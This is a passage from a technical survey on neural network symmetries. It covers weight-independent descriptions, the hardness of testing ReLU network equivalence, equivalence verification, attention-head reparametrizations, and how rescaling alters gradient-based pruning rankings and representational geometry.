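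The last row compares outputs rather than features and shows that rescaling preserved the function. All the feature measures show a change. Most of them are unaffected by rotations or by scaling every neuron by the same factor, but here each neuron has its own factor. The Procrustes distances look large partly because they have no fixed scale. They are 23% to 30% of the largest value possible for these features.

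CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the two networks' patterns of similarity between inputs, still gives a rescaled copy a much higher score than a different architecture, and it gives only 0.01 to 0.06 for a trained network and an untrained one. The scores also depend on the chosen range of rescaling factors, and would approach a perfect match if all the factors were close to 1. Canonical correlation analysis was not tested, but it would have shown no difference because it ignores every invertible linear change of the features. Its critics consider that too permissive. The knowledge matrix does not need this test because it is provably invariant under rescaling.

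### Comparing architectures without alignment

The knowledge matrix has 1,000 rows, one for each class, and 150,529 columns in all three networks, even though the penultimate layer has 2,048 neurons in ResNet-152 and 1,024 in the other two. One can therefore subtract two networks' matrices for the same image without first matching their neurons. However, each image and network needs its own matrix of about 150 million numbers.

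Armenta did this for the same 25,000 images. The average distances, expressed as root-mean-square differences per entry, were 0.0107 between ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, 0.0169 between ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, and 0.0180 between DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. Unlike CKA, which needs a whole set of images, this method gives a distance for each image. For the closest pair, 90% of the images had distances between 0.0054 and 0.0195.

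The ranking is hard to interpret. Soft matching agrees with the matrix distance that ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet are the closest pair, but CKA, the rank correlation of distances and the direct comparison of output probabilities all make them the least similar. Neither the matrix distance nor soft matching corrects for scale, and DenseNet-121's features have more than three times the squared size of the others'. This may be why both measures put the two pairs with DenseNet-121 furthest apart. With three pairs and no known right answer, the experiment shows only that the comparison is possible, which is all Armenta claims.

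### How adversarial changes move the matrix

An adversarial image is a slightly altered image that someone has designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. To study how such changes affect the local affine map, Armenta defines the coherence of a pair of inputs as

(length of the change in output)² / (length of the change in M)².

Small moves of network A's input from (1, 1) show how this works:

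| New input | Change in M | Change in output | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | [0.6, 0, 0] | 0.6 | 1 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | [0.6, 0.7, 0] | 1.3 | 1.99 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | [0.6, −0.7, 0] | −0.1 | 0.01 |

Changing a single coordinate within one region always gives a coherence of 1. Changes to several coordinates can reinforce each other, which raises the coherence to at most d, or cancel, which lowers it. Crossing a neuron's boundary adds a jump to M that contributes nothing to the output, which tends to lower the coherence.

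The experiment used six attack methods, with 200 pairs of original and altered images for each method and network, of which 110 to 200 were usable. On ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, the median coherence was at most 0.23 for every method. The medians were 0.010 to 0.016 for DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, and 0.10 to 0.23 for PGD and APGD, which keep altering the image until the change reaches a size limit. Two older networks, AlexNet and VGG, had medians above 1 for PGD, and AlexNet also did for APGD.

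Any change whose effects on the output largely cancel produces low coherence, as the move to (1.1, 0.9) does, so low coherence does not indicate an attack. Earlier work had also found that gradient-based explanations can change substantially while the output barely changes, and the experiment measures this effect more precisely.

Ranking the attacks by coherence gave nearly the same order across six architectures, the three above plus ResNet-18, AlexNet and VGG. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.921. But ranking them by the change in output alone gave 0.975. The order mostly reflects how far each attack pushes the output past the point where the class flips, which can be seen without the matrix. On a larger set of images and the three main networks, the ranking by coherence was more consistent, at 0.97 compared with 0.82 for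 the ranking by change in output.

In a small test of the role of boundary crossings in VGG, among pairs with similar changes in output, those with more switched neurons tended to have lower coherence. The rank correlations were between −0.30 and −0.34 for the three attacks tested. Armenta treats the explanation as a conjecture.

### Two uses that failed

Leblanc and colleagues proposed using the knowledge matrix to detect adversarial images and reported promising results on small networks for digits and clothing. Armenta compared it with stronger alternatives, using AlexNet on CIFAR-10, 16 attacks and six standard detectors. Each detector was trained on normal images, represented by their penultimate features, all their hidden activations or their knowledge matrices. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

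Penultimate-layer features scored higher than the knowledge matrix with five of the six detectors. With the sixth, the matrix scored 0.550 and the features 0.512, both close to chance. When each description used its best detector for each attack, the features scored higher on all 16 attacks, averaging 0.918 against the matrix's 0.798. Compressing the matrices to 16 dimensions worked better than keeping more, which lowered one detector's score from 0.817 to 0.590. A description that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices in the weights can still be a poor input for a detector, especially when it is very large and unstable.

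The second attempt used J and c to find a counterfactual, the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it to another class. If the formula at x held everywhere, finding it would be a simple linear optimisation problem. Armenta solved 54 such problems, 18 for each of the three main networks. In all 54, the solution lay in a different region, where the formula no longer applied, and the network did not assign the changed image to the intended class.

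Network A shows the same failure on a small scale. Suppose we want to lower its output from 3 to −4 by changing only x₂. The formula at (1, 1) is 6x₁ + 7x₂ − 10, which gives −4 at (1, 0). But neuron 1 switches off between these points, and the actual output at (1, 0) is 0.

### One input gives one region

J and c don't determine where their formula stops being valid. The affine function 6x₁ + 7x₂ − 10 has the same J and c as network A at (1, 1), but at (0, 0) it gives −10, while A gives 0. Knowing the map throughout part of a region doesn't determine where the region ends either. In an example from Armenta, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1) both have the matrix [0 | 0] at every input between −1 and 0, but at 0.75 the first gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.

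The local affine map is therefore complete only near its input. Describing the whole function requires either the map and borders of every linear region, or one map and all the gradient jumps. The first option takes four maps for A. For the five-input networks with about five million cells, the maps alone would take about 30 million numbers.

In practice, one computes the map at selected inputs, each of which takes one forward pass and one backward pass per output. If two networks have the same J and c at an input that lies on no neuron's boundary, they agree on a neighbourhood of that input, whereas equal outputs would show only that they agree at the input itself. However, the neighbourhood may be tiny, and the comparison gives no information about regions that contain none of the selected inputs.

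## How hard it is to test equality and closeness

Comparing two networks at selected inputs can show that they differ, but not that they agree everywhere. The equality problem asks whether two ReLU networks with the same inputs and the same number of hidden layers compute the same function. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for one hidden layer, an algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of bits in the weights. For any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more, the problem is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

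### Testing whether a difference is zero

Running two networks side by side and subtracting their outputs gives one network with the same number of hidden layers. The original functions are equal exactly when this difference network outputs zero everywhere.

The difference between two networks with one hidden layer is affine if its gradient jumps, added up on each hyperplane as in the hyperplane representation, are all zero. For A and A′, the sums are 10 − 10 = 0 on one line and −1 + 1 = 0 on the other, so the difference is affine. An affine function of two inputs is zero everywhere if it is zero at three points that do not lie on a line. Both networks give 0, 0 and −1 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they are equal.

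This shortcut fails with more hidden layers, because bends can appear and disappear from region to region. A "no" answer still has a short proof, which is what membership in coNP means. The proof is an activation pattern of the difference network whose region has positive volume and whose affine map is not zero. We can check it in polynomial time by multiplying out the layers to get the map and using linear programming to confirm that the region has positive volume. A "yes" answer has no known short proof, because the difference has to be zero in every region.

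"Complete" means that every problem in coNP can be translated into this one in polynomial time. A fast equality test would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in coNP and NP.

### A logical formula inside a network

The proof of completeness starts from the satisfiability problem. Given a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂", it asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For d variables, Stargalla and colleagues build the network

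f(x) = max(0, ε − D(x) − P(x)), with ε = 1/(d + 1).

D(x) adds up the distance from each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. P(x) adds up a penalty of max(0, 1 − t) for each clause, where t is the sum of the clause's terms, with xⱼ for a variable and 1 − xⱼ for its negation. The first hidden layer needs four neurons per variable and one per clause, and the second needs one neuron.

For the clauses "not x₁" and "x₁ or x₂", this gives

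f(x) = max(0, 1/3 − D(x) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)).

At (0, 1) both clauses are true and f = 1/3. At each of the other three corners of the unit square, a clause is false and adds a penalty of 1, so f = 0.

D is needed for inputs between the corners. For example, the four clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" cannot all be true, but at (½, ½) every penalty is zero. Since D = 1 there, f is still zero. D is at least ε whenever some input is ε or more away from both 0 and 1. If instead every input is less than ε from 0 or 1, and a clause is false at the nearest corner, that clause's penalty is at least 1 − dε, which equals ε. So f is zero everywhere exactly when no choice satisfies the formula, and checking whether f equals a network that always outputs zero decides satisfiability.

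Random inputs would not reveal the difference. With 20 variables and one satisfying choice, f is positive on less than 10⁻⁴⁴ of the unit cube.

### No fast canonical form for every network

It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute a canonical form for every network with two hidden layers unless P = NP, although Stargalla and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. A canonical form is the same for all weights that give one function and different for different functions, so one could test whether two networks compute the same function by computing their forms and comparing them. The same argument applies to any description that depends only on the function and determines it completely.

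The breakpoints, jumps and one affine map describe the function independently of the weights, but this list can be exponentially long. Another canonical description is never longer than the weights one starts with. It is the set of rational weights that computes the function in a given architecture and takes the fewest bits to write down, with a fixed rule for ties. The underlying obstacle is therefore the difficulty of finding this set, rather than its length.

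### Counting linear regions

The same construction shows that counting linear regions is hard. If the formula has no solution, f has one region, and otherwise f has more than one. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear region is therefore NP-complete, whereas for one hidden layer it takes polynomial time.

Approximate counting is also hard. With a third hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues adjust the network so that each satisfying choice creates exactly 2ᵈ regions, in addition to the one where the output is zero. For 20 variables, the network has either one region or more than a million, so even a very rough estimate would be enough to determine whether a satisfying choice exists. They prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers. It is not known whether a fast approximation exists for one hidden layer.

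### Few inputs and narrow layers

An algorithm can test equality in polynomial time when the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers h are fixed. If each hidden layer has at most n neurons, the number of regions is at most of the order of n raised to the power hd, and the algorithm can check them all. But this bound grows quickly with d. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it is 10⁸ with two inputs and 10⁴⁰ with ten.

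Froese, Grillo and colleagues show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026) that little improvement is possible. They study positivity, which asks whether a network's output is ever greater than zero. For any fixed depth, they prove that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the input dimension d, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. The same bound applies to testing equality, because a network f is never positive exactly when max(0, f) is zero everywhere, and taking the maximum adds only one hidden layer. If the depth is unlimited, testing positivity is NP-hard even with a single input variable.

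The difficulty of some other questions depends less on the dimension d. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) give an algorithm that decides whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two inputs to the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial whose degree does not depend on d. They also prove that restricting the inputs to a small region doesn't make it easy to decide whether a network's output is ever positive. For networks without biases, this is because multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so a network that is positive anywhere is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin.

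The polynomial-time test for generic bottleneck networks with two hidden layers seems to need both of its assumptions. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that equality is coNP-hard to test for bottleneck networks with non-generic weights. They take a hard network and add inputs that it ignores until there are at least as many inputs as neurons in the first layer. This makes the network a bottleneck but leaves its function essentially the same. The weights on the added inputs are all zero, so they are non-generic.

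For wider networks with generic weights, Gegenfurtner and colleagues have an argument for hardness but no proof. Froese, Grillo and colleagues build hard networks from a graph problem, and the largest output of these networks differs by at least 1 between the "yes" and "no" cases. Changing all the weights slightly should preserve this gap, provided that extra neurons keep the output low far from the origin. But a proof needs an efficient rule for choosing changes that are certain to make the weights generic, and the changed weights have to avoid exponentially many exceptional sets.

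All these results concern the hardest networks of a given size. Networks that encode logical formulas may be very unlike trained ones, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks might allow faster algorithms because they seem to have fewer linear regions. But having few regions does not by itself make the test easy, because f has only one region when the formula is unsatisfiable. Two networks trained separately nearly always compute different functions, and one input is usually enough to show this. The difficult cases in practice are networks that should agree, such as a network and its compressed copy.

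### Verifying that two networks are close

Compression rarely preserves a function exactly, so verification tools test weaker properties. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in the set. They are top-1 equivalent if they always predict the same class. A successful verification covers the whole set, which usually contains infinitely many inputs.

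Allowing a tolerance doesn't make the worst case easier. Multiplying the formula network's output weight by a large enough number makes its small difference from zero larger than any chosen ε. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) prove that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. Their exact method sends the whole input set through both networks and splits it whenever a ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others. Both networks are affine on each resulting piece, so linear programming can find their largest difference there. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with every neuron.

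This limits exact methods to small networks. An earlier tool, MILPEquiv, could compare two digit classifiers with 64 input pixels and 84 ReLU neurons in total. Path enumeration did better on four of five ε-equivalence benchmarks, which included networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Its exact version took about 15 hours on nine test cases before further optimisation.

Faster methods replace exact sets with simpler ones that are slightly too large. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes, which write each quantity as a constant plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. If a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 3, its output max(0, z) lies within 0.375 of 0.75z + 0.375, and a new unknown stands for the error. If two identical networks contain this neuron, subtracting their separate approximations gives a possible difference of up to 0.75,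 although the true difference is zero. The paper's tool, VeryDiff, also tracks the difference itself from layer to layer, and for identical networks this tracked difference is zero at every layer.

In eight of nine comparisons for ε-equivalence, VeryDiff was typically more than ten times as fast as the other tool, and in the ninth it was 4.5 times as fast. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, its median speedup over α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, was more than 300. Tracking differences did not help with top-1 equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete. They therefore propose a weaker property that takes classification confidence into account. VeryDiff certified 327% more cases of this property than α,β-CROWN.

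This approach works best when the networks have similar weights in the same positions. It would work poorly on A and A′, because it would compare neuron 1 of A with the rescaled neuron 2. Normalising and aligning the networks first should remove this problem, so a canonical form for permutation and rescaling could help here even though it cannot decide equality in general.

### Close functions without close weights

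On a bounded set of inputs, a small enough change in the weights makes only a small change in the function. The reverse is not true. Consider a narrow triangular spike:

s(x) = 0.01·max(0, 10,000x + 1) − 0.02·max(0, 10,000x) + 0.01·max(0, 10,000x − 1).

The function rises from zero at x = −0.0001 to 0.01 at x = 0 and returns to zero at x = 0.0001. It stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slopes are 100 and −100, and its gradient jumps are 100, −200 and 100.

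Rescaling cannot make all these weights small. With three hidden neurons, each breakpoint needs its own neuron. The absolute values of the middle neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 200, so at least one of them is 14.1 or more. In contrast, a network that computes the zero function can have all its weights equal to zero.

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020) prove more generally, in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, that if the first hidden layer has at least three neurons, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs approach zero everywhere on a bounded set while their steepest slopes grow without limit. Any weights that compute these functions in the same architecture must also grow without limit, because the steepest slope is at most a constant times a fixed power of the largest weight. Petersen and colleagues point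 out that the error during training can be very small while the weights are still far from the best ones.

The theorem measures distance from one fixed set of weights, here all zeros. The distance can be small if one may also choose the weights for the zero function. Setting only the spike's three output weights to zero gives the zero function and changes no weight by more than 0.02. Searching over both fibers could find this pair, but canonical forms fix one representative of each function in advance.

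The spike looks very different depending on the description:

| Quantity | Zero function, all weights zero | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| Largest output | 0 | 0.01 |
| Area under the graph | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Steepest slope | 0 | 100 |
| Gradient jumps | none | 100, −200, 100 |
| L¹ path norm | 0 | 400.02 |
| Largest weight after balancing | 0 | 14.1 |
| Output weights after normalising | 0, 0, 0 | 100, −200, 100 |

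These differences, unlike the instability of sorting, reflect a real change in the function, which gains three breakpoints. Small jumps at fixed breakpoints change the output only a little over a bounded region, but large jumps can also have a small effect. For example, making the spike a hundred times narrower with the same slopes lowers its height to 0.0001 without changing the jumps.

The three jumps add up to zero, so a comparison that blurred the breakpoints over a distance much larger than 0.0001 would barely be affected by the spike. But it would also lose the completeness of the exact description, because different functions could look almost the same. Neuron signatures can also miss the spike. If 1,000 sample inputs are spread at random between −1 and 1, an average of 0.1 fall inside the spike, and if none do, all three neurons have the same signature.

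### Including slopes in the distance

The spike is close to zero in output but not in slope. In *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019) therefore use a Sobolev norm, which depends on the largest difference in slope as well as in output. They study inverse stability, which means that, given weights for one function, every nearby function can be produced by nearby weights.

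Even with this stronger norm, a small change in the function can require a large change in the weights. Two copies of the neuron max(0, x₁), each with output weight 1, compute 2·max(0, x₁). Adding 0.01·max(0, x₂) changes the slope by at most 0.01. But if the network has only two neurons, one of the copies must switch its input from x₁ to x₂, which changes one of its weights by at least 1. A neuron with incoming weights (5, 0) and output weight 0 causes a similar problem, because its incoming weights must change direction before it can contribute a small multiple of max(0, x₂).

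Neurons that face in opposite directions are another obstacle. In the earlier variant of network C, reversing all three neurons changes the slope by only 0.001.

Berner and colleagues recover stability for networks with one hidden layer and no biases by excluding these cases. They require that each neuron's largest incoming and outgoing weights have the same size, that no two neurons have the same direction, and that every neuron has positive weights on two particular inputs, so that no two can be opposites. If the slopes of two such networks differ by at most δ, some weights within 4√δ of the first network's weights produce the second function. For δ = 0.0001, no weight has to move by more than 0.04. The square root arises because the incoming and outgoing weights have the same size, so a neuron that contributes a slope of 0.0001 has incoming and outgoing weights of 0.01.

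Networks that meet these restrictions can still compute functions with biases. Adding two constant inputs, 1 and −1, and one hidden neuron is enough to reproduce any network with one hidden layer. However, the slopes must then also be close for values of the two added inputs that the network never receives in use. Berner and colleagues leave the question of stability open for deeper networks, because each ReLU can discard part of the previous layer's output, so stability can fail in more ways.

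## What changes with the weights when trained networks are interpreted

Researchers usually interpret a trained network by studying its weights, gradients or hidden activations, all of which can change while the network's function stays the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a quantity that changes in this way describes one set of weights, not the model. Most recent tests of such quantities use transformers, whose attention layers allow far more changes that preserve the function than ReLU layers do.

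### Changes of basis inside an attention head

A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and each layer has several heads that work in parallel. For a token with row vector x, a head computes a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V. The score that token m gives to token n is the inner product of m's query and n's key:

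(xₘW_Q)(xₙW_K)ᵀ = xₘ(W_QW_Kᵀ)xₙᵀ.

The softmax function turns the scores for token m into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the tokens' values using these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O.

Queries and keys affect the result only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix S, one can therefore replace W_Q by W_QS and W_K by W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ, because

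W_QS·(W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QSS⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ.

Similarly, replacing W_V by W_VT and W_O by T⁻¹W_O preserves W_VW_O. A ReLU neuron allows only a positive scale factor because the activation function is applied between its incoming and outgoing weights. No such function is applied between queries and keys, or between values and the output matrix.

Take a head with 2 × 2 matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

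W_Q = [1 0; 0 1], W_K = [2 1; 0 1], S = [1 1; 0 1].

The new matrices are W_QS = [1 1; 0 1] and W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ = [1 1; −1 1]. Both pairs have the product [2 0; 1 1]. For the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), this gives:

| Quantity | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Key of the first token | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Key of the second token | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Cosine between the keys | 0.45 | 0 |
| Scores from the first token's query | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
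| Scores from the second token's query | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The angle between the keys changes, but every score stays the same. Yao and colleagues apply this point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. Two models that compute the same function could therefore discard the keys for different tokens. Yao and colleagues dispute the use of the keys' geometry to explain KeyDiff's performance, but not the measured performance itself.

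### How much freedom remains

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about attention without position encoding. If two layers compute the same function, then reordering the heads and changing the bases inside them turns one layer into the other. The theorem assumes that every matrix has full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. Two heads with the same product would average the tokens in the same way, so their value-output products would affect the layer's output only through their sum.

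Many language models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove a corresponding theorem under the same two assumptions. Near the given weights, the only weights that compute the same function are those obtained by applying one invertible matrix S and one invertible matrix T to each group. S changes the shared key matrix and all the query matrices that use it, and T changes the shared value matrix and the corresponding output matrices. This theorem also leaves out position encoding.

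Rotary position encoding, which is widespread in language models, reduces the freedom in the query and key matrices. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes xₘW_QRW_Kᵀxₙᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. S now cancels only if it commutes with these rotations, so it can only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates. Tran and colleagues prove that the query and key matrices have no other freedom, again under conditions that hold for generic weights. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom.

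For a head with 128 coordinates, the number of free parameters in S falls from 128², or 16,384, to 128. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives a formula that combines this reduction with grouping. If a layer has 32 such heads in eight groups and uses rotary encoding, the formula reduces the total for the queries and keys from 524,288 to 1,024.

The matrix S in the 2 × 2 example does not commute with rotations. For two tokens whose distance gives R = [0 −1; 1 0], the original head has W_QRW_Kᵀ = [−1 −1; 2 0], while the changed head has [0 −2; 1 −1]. With rotary encoding, the two heads therefore compute different functions even though they have the same W_QW_Kᵀ. A complete description of how the head scores tokens must include W_QRW_Kᵀ for every distance.

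The remaining freedom can still change cosines, because each pair of coordinates can be scaled separately. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first pair of coordinates in every key by 3 and dividing the first pair in every query by 3 preserves all the scores but raises the cosine between these two keys to 0.8.

### Invariant parts of a network

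The products describe what a head does with the vectors it receives, but the basis of those vectors is also partly arbitrary. In models with RMSNorm, a common way of normalising the vectors between layers, we can rotate all the vectors by an orthogonal matrix U and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the network's function. This changes W_QW_Kᵀ to UᵀW_QW_KᵀU. So although the product is invariant under changes inside the head, it is not invariant under every change that preserves the network's function.

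Layers might also compensate for each other in less obvious ways. Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Nguyen and Montúfar show that the symmetries of the parts account for all the continuous symmetries of the whole if the function of the whole determines the function of each part, and vice versa. This condition fails even for two layers that only multiply by matrices, because a product does not determine its factors.

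*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes computing and training directly with invariant quantities such as W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O. It presents a mathematical framework but no benchmarks. Storage could be an obstacle. For token vectors of length 4,096 and a head of size 128, W_Q and W_K together contain about 1 million numbers, while their product contains about 17 million. The product has rank at most 128, so most of those numbers are redundant, much like those in a list of path products.

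### Rankings by gradient size

Some pruning methods rank the parts of a network by the length of the loss gradient with respect to their weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether such rankings survive a rescaling. Multiplying a head's W_Q by c and dividing its W_K by c divides the first gradient by c and multiplies the second by c. If their original lengths are p and q, their joint length becomes

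√(p²/c² + q²c²),

which has no upper limit when both gradients are non-zero. For example, a head with p = q = 3 has a joint length of 4.24 and ranks above one with p = q = 1, whose joint length is 1.41. Rescaling the second head with c = 5 raises its length to 5.00 and reverses the order. Kim proves that separate scale factors for the heads can produce any ranking at all.

In each test, Kim rescaled a trained model, checked that its outputs were numerically the same, and then compared the gradients. In 66 tests of attention layers in text classifiers, no predicted label changed, but the median overlap between the top-three heads before and after rescaling was only one head in three. Kim also tested gradient clipping, which private training uses to shorten any example's gradient that exceeds a threshold. Rescaling changed whether the gradient was clipped for a median of 20.8% of the examples.

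Such changes can greatly affect a pruned model's accuracy. In the most extreme of 14 tests that ranked the heads of a whole network, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from ELECTRA, a language model trained here to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The lists of heads to remove before and after rescaling differed in four heads. Pruning by the list from the original trained weights gave an accuracy of 50.92%, about the level of chance, while pruning by the list from the rescaled weights gave 94.84%.

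The rescalings in these tests were stronger than the imbalances in eight public models, which needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired matrices. The tests therefore show how far a ranking can move but don't measure how wrong a typical ranking is. Even mild rescaling changed accuracy after pruning by 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, though by less than one point on the sentiment task. Some compression tools rescale weights, so the order of steps in a compression pipeline can influence which heads it removes.

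Three alternatives gave the same top-three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests: removing each head and measuring the effect, multiplying the length of each block of weights by the length of its gradient, and balancing the weights first. The last two cancel only scale factors, but Kim also derives a score for a pair of matrices that stays the same under any invertible S. A consistent choice of heads can still be a poor one, and pruning after balancing sometimes harmed accuracy. Gradients with respect to the input stay the same under all these changes to the weights, because they depend only on the function.

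### Counting the directions in hidden activations

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a method for judging whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method finds the main directions in which a language model's hidden vectors vary across the text, then measures how much of the answer's hidden vectors lies in those directions.

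Parallel analysis is used to choose how many directions to keep. It shuffles each coordinate separately across the tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the leading directions that have more variance than the shuffled data. Rotating the hidden vectors can change how many directions it keeps, because rotation changes the variances of the shuffled data but not those of the real data along its leading directions. Suppose the vectors vary only along the first coordinate, with variance 4. Shuffling doesn't change that variance, so the method drops the direction. After a rotation by 45 degrees, two coordinates each have variance 2, and shuffling breaks the correlation between them. With many tokens, the shuffled data has a variance of only about 2 in every direction of that plane, so the method keeps the original direction, which still has variance 4.

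Karasan rotated the hidden vectors of five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and adjusted their weights to compensate. The texts came from financial filings, scientific papers and a question-answering dataset. With five rotations per model, this gave 75 comparisons:

| Result | Median |
|---|---|
| Texts for which the number of directions changed | 79% |
| Size of the change, from a typical count of 39 | 2 |
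| Texts for which the verdict on the evidence changed | 26% |
| Questions for which the scores of the two texts changed order | 10% |

Repeating the shuffling without a rotation changed none of 1,200 verdicts, so chance does not explain the differences. The threshold for a verdict stayed where Karasan had set it for the original weights. Resetting it after each rotation might have recovered some verdicts, but it would not have restored the order of the pairs of texts that switched.

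Other ways of generating the comparison data do not fully avoid the problem. Karasan proves that no method using only the hidden vectors can simultaneously preserve the distribution of each coordinate, follow every rotation consistently, and alter the correlations between coordinates. Two scores that use only inner products between tokens changed by less than 10⁻⁷ under rotation and distinguished texts with and without evidence about as well.

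### One function with many geometries

Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience often compare networks, or a network and a brain, through the inner products between each one's responses to pairs of inputs. These inner products are called the representational geometry. They stay the same when the responses are rotated, but not when each neuron is rescaled separately.

In network A, the inputs (1, 1), (4, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 1). The first hidden vector has an inner product of 6 with the second and 1 with the third. If we divide neuron 1's activation by ten and multiply neuron 2's by ten, and adjust the output weights to compensate, the function stays the same but the inner products become 0.06 and 100. The first input now appears more similar to the third than to the second.

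In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that, in networks with one hidden layer, the symmetries they study act on the hidden activations in only three ways: scaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons whose contributions to the output cancel or can be absorbed elsewhere. Even adding a neuron with output weight zero, the simplest case, changes the inner product between the hidden activations of any two inputs that activate it. In their examples, ReLU networks that computed exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated representational geometries, while networks that computed different functions had highly correlated ones.

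Theiss and colleagues prove that as a ReLU network gets wider, its possible correlations with a fixed reference geometry cover a growing range, up to a limit that is the same whatever function the network computes. If no input is an affine combination of the others, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 20 such inputs, 189 neurons beyond the minimum width are enough for this.

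Choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares can remove this freedom. Under conditions given by Theiss and colleagues, this choice eliminates unnecessary neurons, and all the remaining solutions have the same geometry. Each breakpoint hyperplane then contributes to the sum in proportion to a quantity much like the size of its gradient jump, except that the length of the incoming weights includes the bias. Training with weight decay may not reach this minimum. Theiss and colleagues analyze a large family of symmetries but do not claim to describe the whole fiber.

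### What equal outputs fix

Equal behaviour does constrain the last hidden layer of a language model. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models whose final hidden vectors h and h* have the same length d. Matrices Λ and Λ* turn these vectors into output scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the scores are equal for every input, then

Λ*h* = Λh.

When Λ* has rank d, it has a left inverse, and multiplying by that inverse gives h* as a fixed matrix times h. If Λ also has rank d and the vectors h span the whole space, the matrix is invertible. If the output layer has biases, the relation can be affine instead of linear. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs are close but not identical, with an error that depends on how well-conditioned the output layer is.

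The theorem can fail without the rank condition. Networks C and C′ compute the same function, but no affine map relates their hidden activations. Each has three hidden neurons and only one output, so its output matrix has rank 1 and does not meet the condition. Language models can meet it more easily because they usually have many more output scores than final-layer coordinates. The theorem does not cover earlier layers.

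An affine relation preserves less than many comparisons assume. Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by the changes that leave them the same:

| Measurement | Rotation | One scale factor for all coordinates | Any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of independent directions | same | same | same |
| Canonical correlations between two networks | same | same | same |
| Angles, cosines and CKA | same | same | can change |
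| Lengths and distances | same | can change | can change |

Which column of the table applies depends on where in the network one measures. The last column applies to the queries and keys of attention without position encoding. For the vectors between the layers of a model with RMSNorm, the only known way to change them without changing the model's function is to rotate them, which preserves every measurement in the table.

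Some comparisons also mix objects that a change of basis affects differently. A linear probe is a list of coefficients that reads a property from a hidden vector, while a steering vector is added to the hidden vector to alter the model's behaviour. Suppose both are (1, 1), and a change of basis multiplies the first coordinate of the hidden vector by 10. The steering vector becomes (10, 1), but the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.20, although the probe's reading of the steering vector is still 2.

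### Function or mechanism

One objection to the demand for invariance is that training produces one particular set of weights, and people use that set. Yao and colleagues accept that its geometry is a fact about the trained network, but argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from it must show that the geometry recurs across random starts and training runs.

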